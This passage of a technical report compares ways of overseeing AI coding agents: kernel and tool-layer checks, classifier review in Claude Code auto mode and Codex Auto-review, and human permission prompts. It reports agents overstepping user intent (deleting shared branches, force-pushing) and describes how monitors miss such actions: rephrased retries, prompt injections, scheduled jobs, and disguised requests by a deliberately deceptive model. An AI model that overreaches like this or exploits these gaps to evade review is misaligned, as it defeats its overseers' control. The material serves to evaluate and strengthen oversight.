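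| Harness | 5 | Checked all 7 tool calls and none of the direct actions |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | 13 | Checked none of the tool calls and 7 of the 8 direct actions |

Adding a gateway to a harness check gave the check more information but didn't cover any more actions. A harness check together with ActPlane would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. The remaining action sent data over UDP, a network protocol for which ActPlane had no suitable hook.

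ActPlane's kernel hooks missed all seven tool calls to a server, although a kernel check could in principle observe such calls. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. Buyers should ask for a list of covered actions, because they can't tell what a product checks just from knowing that it runs in the kernel.

Five of the 15 paths bypass every design outside the kernel. One is a scheduled job, where an agent schedules a command for midnight and the operating system's scheduler starts it long after the tool call has ended. Even a kernel check may miss the command if the check follows only programs that the agent itself started.

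The replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the coverage figures for the other 11 are predictions. Some of the classification is also debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tool as an example of a path that harness checks don't cover, but a harness can examine the file name before running that tool, though it can't confirm what the tool's code does afterward. "Checked" means only that a check made a decision, which may have been wrong.

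### When one layer is enough

A tool-layer check can be enough for an agent that has a few fixed tools and no shell, as long as each tool performs only its declared functions. A kernel check can be enough for rules about particular files or programs on one machine, such as a ban on writing outside the project folder. Either check can replace the other only when both sets of conditions hold, so that a tool call directly causes a local action that the rule specifies exactly.

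Most coding agents don't fit these conditions and need both kinds of check. They have a shell, so a tool-layer check misses much of what their commands do, and they often use GitHub or other remote services, where a kernel check can't distinguish a permitted request from a forbidden one.

The delay is small enough to use both checks. A local gateway with a database record adds an estimated 15 milliseconds per call, and ActPlane adds up to 10.7. Together they would add up to about 1.2 seconds over 46 calls, or 0.24% of the 8.1-minute task. Keeping two sets of rules consistent is probably a bigger problem than the delay.

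*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a way to connect the two. A rule check first decides whether a tool call may run. A privileged program then lists the files and servers the call needs and loads the list into the kernel, which applies it to every process the call starts. For `pip install requests`, the list could include the package server and the project's library folder but leave out the user's passwords. Updating kernel rules this often seems feasible, since a new rule took an average of 26.3 microseconds to reach ActPlane's kernel program. That figure doesn't include the harder step of deciding what belongs on the list.

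### A benchmark that would settle the comparison

Nobody has yet timed in-process and kernel checks on the same work with the same rules. Live runs vary too much to reveal such small delays. *AgentSpy* (2026) ran each selected task ten times with monitoring tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference, although the experiments used 730 million tokens.

A better benchmark would replay a fixed sequence of calls:

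- **Calls:** About 46 calls in realistic proportions, roughly 40% file operations and 37% shell commands, with some requests to remote services. The logs that Richards and colleagues published include the arguments of real calls, but somebody would have to reconstruct the projects, because the dataset doesn't contain the commits.
- **Checks:** No check, an in-process check, a gateway, a kernel check, and a gateway combined with a kernel check. All would run on the same machine, with the same rules wherever a layer can express them and an audit log that survives a crash. Each would run once with one container per session and once with a new container for every shell command.
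- **Violations:** Direct tool calls, scripts, background processes, scheduled jobs and emails to the wrong person, along with harmless actions that resemble them.
- **Results:** The mean, p50 and p99 delay per call, the processor time, the number of kernel events, and the false positive and false negative rates.

A separate kernel sensor should confirm which actions took effect, as in guardscope, but only in untimed runs, because the sensor itself adds time. An in-process check adds only 3 milliseconds to a session, which couldn't be measured reliably even in a replay, so the benchmark would also need to time each check on its own.

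A replay also can't show how an agent reacts when a check stops it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues therefore replayed a recording up to the decision and then let a live agent continue for up to five tool steps. The benchmark could do the same and count the extra model turns. Each extra turn would probably take longer than all 46 gateway checks combined.

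## Review of actions by another AI model

A gateway or a kernel can check which command an agent runs, but not whether the user wanted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A general rule about git wouldn't settle this case, because the same command is fine when the user has asked for it.

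In model review, a second AI model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, and decides whether to allow the action. This is now the default for many developers. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in *auto mode* on every plan, and this mode uses model review. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called *Auto-review*.

### How auto mode decides

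Most tool calls in auto mode never reach the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the *classifier*. Claude Code takes each call through up to four steps:

1. It compares the call with the user's own rules, which can allow it, refuse it or require a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that would allow almost anything, such as one that permits every command beginning with `python`.
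2. It lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review, since the user can inspect and undo edits through version control. Edits to a few protected files still go to the classifier. These include the `.git` folder and the shell's start-up files, where a change can make commands run later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier reads the session so far and writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
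4. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same text again, now with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides.

`pip install requests` is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier unless a rule already covers it. The default policy permits installing packages that the project lists as dependencies. Neither the classifier nor a gateway examines the installation code inside the package.

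The classifier has an advantage with `release.sh`, the script that hid a forbidden commit, because it receives the earlier call that wrote the script and is instructed to judge what the script does when the agent runs it.

Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action (for example, "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier"), and the outputs because they can contain prompt injections. In tests of other combinations, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes when it received everything. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that the user had plainly requested.

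Without tool outputs, the classifier can't always tell what a command will do. For example, an agent might run `rm -rf "$DIR"`, which deletes the folder named in the variable `DIR`. If that name came from the output of an earlier command, the classifier can't know which folder will be deleted. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now blocks such a command until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in full. Claude Code also runs `git status` before a command that could discard work and passes the result to the classifier.

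A separate program scans tool outputs before the agent reads them. If a web page seems to contain a prompt injection, the program adds a warning but still passes the page to the agent. To succeed, an attacker has to mislead the agent despite any warning and then get the resulting action past a classifier that never received the page.

Agents can also hand part of a task to another agent. The classifier reviews the assignment, then each action, then the finished work. Without the review of the assignment, the second agent's instructions would look as if they came from the user. Review is less complete in Code Mode, a feature that lets the agent write a program containing several tool calls. Anthropic states that the classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, and doesn't review the calls inside it.

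### What the two stages save

Let the *flagged share* be the fraction of reviewed calls that the first filter answers with "yes". The average cost of a review is then:

review cost = filter cost + flagged share × reasoning cost

The filter writes only one token, but providers also charge for the session it reads. They charge much less for text that the model has recently processed and kept in a *cache*. The two stages use the same prompt except for the final instruction, so almost all of the second stage's prompt comes from the cache.

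Anthropic's changelog lists its model Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written and $0.20 per million read from the cache. At those prices, for example, a second stage that reads a 20,000-token prompt and writes 300 tokens of reasoning costs 1.6 cents if the prompt is cached and 17.2 cents if it isn't. The table uses an assumed flag rate of 8.5% for the filter and excludes any charge for storing text in the cache.

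| Design | Filter's prompt not cached | 95% of the filter's prompt cached |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on every call | 17.2 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Filter, then reasoning on flagged calls | 16.1 cents | 1.3 cents |

If the filter has to read the whole prompt from scratch, splitting the review into two stages saves only 6%, because reading costs much more than reasoning. If most of the prompt is still in the cache from the previous check, the split saves almost half. Anthropic confirms that the second stage uses the cache but doesn't say how much the filter can reuse. The classifier normally runs on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the amounts in the table are only examples.

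The split should save more time than money. A model produces tokens one at a time, so a one-token answer arrives much sooner than a 300-token answer.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Error measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
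| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false positives and adds false negatives. It released about 95% of the flagged harmless calls and about 11% of the real overreaching actions.

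The 17% amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found none that did more good than harm.

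The synthetic attempts were easier to catch, even though many were disguised. Sending a password file to an unknown server is suspicious whatever the user has said, while a force-push is dangerous only if the user didn't want it. A low miss rate on synthetic attacks therefore doesn't imply a low miss rate on an overeager agent's actions.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% false positive rate include those that pass without review, such as file reads. If they do, the rate among the calls that the classifier reviewed is higher.

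### Why most blocked actions are harmless

Dangerous actions are presumably rare, so even a false positive rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. Nobody has published the real number of dangerous actions, but suppose it is 10 in 10,000. With a miss rate of 17%, auto mode would block about 8 of those 10, along with about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. About five out of six blocked actions would then be harmless.

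| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The filter alone would catch about one more of the 10 dangerous actions, but it would block about 850 harmless ones.

If a person had to decide on all 48 blocked actions, 40 of the interruptions would be unnecessary. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false positive usually adds one model turn of about 11.5 seconds, or 46 milliseconds per call when averaged over all harmless calls.

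Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 false blocks, more than three times the number in a 99th-percentile session. But false blocks probably cluster, because an agent that needs a server the classifier doesn't recognise will keep trying to use it.

A drawback of letting the agent continue is that it can rephrase a deletion command, and each new version is another chance for the classifier to miss it. If the misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since the classifier also receives the earlier attempts.

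The number of refusals is easy to misread. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that about 10% of sessions in one team at a customer, the software company Gusto, included a refusal, and calls this "evidence the classifier is doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal even if each consisted of only 26 calls, all harmless. Somebody would have to examine the refused actions to find out how many should have been refused.

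### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies on a sandbox for most of its protection. In its default mode, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must request approval for anything else. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user, so the second agent never reviews actions the sandbox already permits.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a count from OpenAI's own use, which they describe as illustrative:

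| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted somebody in manual mode. Review by a model reduces the escalation rate to a person from 7.2% to 0.03%. The number of interruptions depends largely on what happens to the calls that the model won't approve. Vorwerck describes a home-made reviewer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person over Slack. For 10,000 actions, that person would have received about 1,000 requests.

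The sandbox also saves model time. Richards and colleagues found that shell commands made up 37.4% of calls. If auto mode had to review every shell command, 10,000 calls would lead to 3,740 quick checks and, with 8.5% of them flagged, about 320 reasoned reviews. Codex would run 720 reviews, all by a reasoning model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low setting), with no quick filter. The numbers of reasoned reviews are of the same order, but Codex leaves thousands of shell commands to the sandbox, so an agent can delete half the project inside its permitted folder without triggering a review.

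According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs. It can also look things up, but rarely does. This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's choice. The Codex reviewer can find out where a file name or job number came from, but an attacker's text can also reach it.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had themselves approved. The other 0.9% are false positives only if the users were right, and some users may have approved requests without reading them. For dangerous actions, Trębacz and colleagues report *recall*, the share that the reviewer caught:

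| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The 99.3% recall covers injections that try to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The MonitoringBench figure is lenient in another way, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even one taken after the harm was done.

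OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% on overeager agents and Anthropic's 17% for auto mode don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox.

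If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50 in one turn, Codex stops the agent. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs or permitting `cargo test`, a command that runs a project's tests. A rule permitting every command that starts with `python` would also reduce reviews but would remove most of the protection. Internally, OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with a list of permitted network destinations and rules for particular commands.

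### How long a review takes and who pays for it

Neither company gives a time per review in its published accounts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, mentions only "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors added latency and that Auto-review is slower than running without checks.

Son's model checks, which took 0.36 to 2.6 seconds each with a small model, allow a rough estimate. A session of 46 calls, with 37.4% of them reviewed, needs about 17 quick answers, which would take 6 to 44 seconds at those speeds. One or two calls would go on to the second stage, adding another 17 seconds if reasoning takes as long as an average model step. The total is 23 to 61 seconds, or 5–13% of the median task time of 8.1 minutes. The rule checks added less than 0.3%.

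Codex would review about three calls in such a session. At 11.5 seconds each, the reviews would add 38 seconds, or 8%, though low-effort reasoning may well be faster.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes token use just as vaguely, as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call", although every separate check sends part of the transcript as well as the proposed action. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers within about a month.

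Since then, Anthropic has also moved many reviews to its own servers, where they run as part of the requests that Claude Code already makes to the agent's model. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent guide, dates this change to 19 September and reports that it ended the charge for Enterprise, API and cloud customers too. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, a server-side review involves no separate call to charge for, but some sessions still use separate calls, which count towards those customers' usage. This can happen when a company's gateway strips out the request for a review.

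Server-side review presumably saves a network trip, but it can fail. If the server gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, and it can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic removed the fallback to a separate classifier in some set-ups with telemetry or feature flags switched off, so Claude Code now asks the user or refuses the call in those set-ups. Operators can't tell from the 0.4% figure how many harmless actions will fail for these reasons.

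### Retests and later versions

Auto mode has changed since the March test. Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default classifier, and the list of blocked actions now also includes fetching a machine's cloud credentials and deleting shared temporary files by pattern. New rules can catch more dangerous actions but also block more harmless ones, so both the 17% and the 0.4% may be out of date.

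Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project and its surroundings. When Apollo retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

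Part of that improvement could come from tuning against the shared attacks. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this group, the new one missed nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

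Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test prompt injections. The test used 72 scenarios and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three recent Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models without auto mode (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

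The zero is weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The test provides more evidence about Auto-review. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way in both modes, Auto-review and its sandbox stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is well below the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own test, possibly because some attacks never triggered a review. The agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

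Anthropic and OpenAI produced or paid for all of these error rates. Sistla and colleagues tested auto mode independently of both companies, although they were presenting a competing system. In their test, auto mode blocked 9.7% of harmless runs, roughly what a block rate of 0.4% per call would produce in runs of about 26 calls.

In Anthropic's own study, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, but the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

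## What human approval of individual actions catches

A person who reviews an agent's actions knows what they wanted the agent to do, and this is their one advantage over any classifier. But they have to judge each action from an on-screen prompt. For `pip install requests`, they see the command and choose whether to run it. To be sure of the answer, they would have to find out which version pip will download, what its installation code does and which files that code can reach. Few people would do this in the middle of a task, so approving the command mostly means trusting the package.

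### What a permission prompt leaves out

Even a simple edit can be hard to recognise in an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense shell script that tested whether the file existed, edited it with `sed -i` and searched the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the agent has access to. Short commands can hide more. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

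Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't made the effects clear (some reports had both problems). People publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts don't show how often approval prompts work.

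A full description of the command may not be enough for a reviewer to catch a violation either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. To refuse for the right reason, the reviewer has to remember the original restriction and know how the agent made the file several steps earlier, and a conventional approval prompt shows neither.

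### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that disables the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

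Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because it depends mainly on how often the agent asks for something objectionable. Suppose again that 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. A perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9% of requests. Real users refuse 30 times as many, presumably because they also refuse harmless commands that they consider pointless or mistaken.

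The 39% rejection rate for plans isn't directly comparable to the rate for individual actions, because a plan contains many decisions and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. If each step had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, and users rejected any plan with a step they objected to, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans. The same degree of care could therefore produce both figures.

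A rising approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers have become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, but they also took longer to respond. The longer response times suggest that they weren't approving changes without checking them, but may only reflect a growing backlog.

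Measuring attention requires planting requests that people ought to refuse and counting how many they refuse.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

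The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the command. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
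| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. In this study, people were little help with cases that were hard for the classifier.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but testers who refused 5% of dangerous commands may barely have been distinguishing them from other prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts, and part of the drop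 would reflect which testers got that far rather than the length of the session.

If reviewers do catch fewer harmful actions as they answer more prompts, there could be two causes. They may get tired, or they may learn from 50 harmless prompts that the next one is probably harmless too. Both count as approval fatigue, but a break would help only with tiredness. The learned expectation is harder to change because it is correct nearly every time.

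Long before AI agents existed, researchers knew that people often approve requests without paying much attention. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android phones, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permissions apps requested at installation. They also cite a 2010 experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Research on browser warnings in 2013 was more encouraging, because it found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

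The 13.6% figure may not hold for ordinary work. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance is a smaller concern than the setting. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose. Some may have sensibly assumed that no command could do much harm in a test environment. Developers would probably look more closely at a command that could delete their own work, and they would know better which commands made sense. However, the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

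The company that designed and paid for the comparison also sells auto mode. It didn't publish the list of commands, the share of harmless prompts that the testers refused, or the number of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Without that last number, the score is hard to interpret, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result, since auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% in the March test, but that test used other commands and an earlier version.

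Classifiers are also well suited to catching clearly dangerous commands. But in the March test, auto mode missed about nine overreaching actions, all of which somebody had refused or flagged. People working on their own projects evidently notice some overreach that a classifier would let through, though not always in time.

Auto mode probably catches more plainly dangerous commands than a typical user who clicks through prompts. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the setting probably doesn't explain all of it. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of what an attentive developer would catch.

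### Independent measurements

Two studies by researchers outside the AI companies found much higher detection rates. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them malicious. Four groups of 20 used different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious actions refused | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
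| The exact arguments as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last prompt would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor.

Better information helped, but it took time to read. From the first prompt to the third, detection rose by roughly one percentage point for each extra second. People also rated the longer prompts as considerably more demanding. It is uncertain whether the fourth prompt was better than the third, since the estimated difference in unsafe approvals ranges from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, both prompts had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

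The last prompt gets its facts from software that records where each file's contents came from. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues let this software block actions by itself. With one of the two agents, harm fell from 52 to 6 of 120 malicious runs, and the median check took 24 milliseconds. The software had complete logs and the user's restrictions in a form it could apply, which many real set-ups lack.

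In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 belonged to the assigned task and 7 went beyond it. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, but also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. They took 142 seconds per person, or about 8 seconds per decision.

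Participants' answers varied with the action. Of the participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. If they had all approved everything without reading, these rates would not differ. The measure has a weakness, however, because some participants may have welcomed the call to the airport even though nobody had asked for it.

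In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions here. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Of 56 overreaching actions that participants had said beforehand they would never allow, they approved 24 when asked. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control is little evidence that a user is protected.

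The three studies of approval prompts give very different detection rates:

| Study | Requests that people should have refused | Share refused | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 16.3 s (median) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 7.9 s (mean) |

The difference probably comes partly from how common the bad requests were, since a person who has just refused one request has reason to read the next one carefully. In the two independent studies, reviewing was also the participants' whole job, while the testers had coding work to do. Real work resembles the testers' situation in both respects, so the rates in the independent studies are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The studies still show that people can judge many requests when they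 look at them, and that a conventional prompt leaves out information they could use.

People may notice even less outside approval prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate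 was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, though, so the share that contain serious harm depends on how many harmless ones were flagged. As an invented example, suppose six of 10,000 sessions in each mode did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 sessions with manual approval and 250 with auto mode, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either mode, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of harm per session.

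Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a production database may keep manual approval because the agent has more opportunities to do serious damage there. A fair comparison would assign modes at random, or at least match sessions by the kind of work. Serious, unrequested harm does occur in the data in sessions with manual approval, but the data is not enough to determine which mode prevents more of it.

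### How practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

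About three-quarters of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access. These habits are sensible, but they work only when the danger is visible in the request. Zhong and colleagues point out that a familiar command such as `cargo build`, which compiles a program, looks just as harmless when a malicious component in the project reads the user's private login key.

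Time pressure reduces attention further. One interviewee complained that approving each request defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A system that learned from such approvals would grant standing permissions based on a tired user's habits.

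Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action this way. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the finished code also won't reveal that a command copied a password while the agent was working.

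Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't mainly due to heavy users hearing about more incidents and facing more prompts. Warning developers about incidents may therefore do little to improve their decisions.

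Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. Self-reports probably overstate how carefully people read, because few people like to admit to reading carelessly.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 research and open-source systems as well as commercial agents. It finds that commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails.

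Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user intends. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. An approval prompt covers one action, but a person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean the agent shouldn't use the password at all.

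## How many actions a person can review, and what supervision costs in total

A person who spends 15 seconds on each decision can make 240 an hour. At that speed, reviewing all 10,000 actions in the count by Trębacz and colleagues would take about 42 hours. Reviewing only the 720 requests to leave the sandbox would take 3 hours, and reviewing the three cases that Codex finally referred to the user would take 45 seconds.

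The 15 seconds is an assumption, but it lies within the range that studies of approval prompts have measured.

| Time per decision | All 10,000 actions | 720 requests | 3 referred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s (Yan, approval of every action) | 22 h | 1.6 h | 24 s |
| 15 s (assumed) | 42 h | 3 h | 45 s |
| 33 s (Hossain and colleagues, prompt arranged around the consequence) | 92 h | 6.6 h | 1.7 min |
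| 2 min (assumed, for a hard case) | 333 h | 24 h | 6 min |

The last row is probably the most realistic for the three referred cases. The reviewing model had already refused them, so they are likely to be harder than average.

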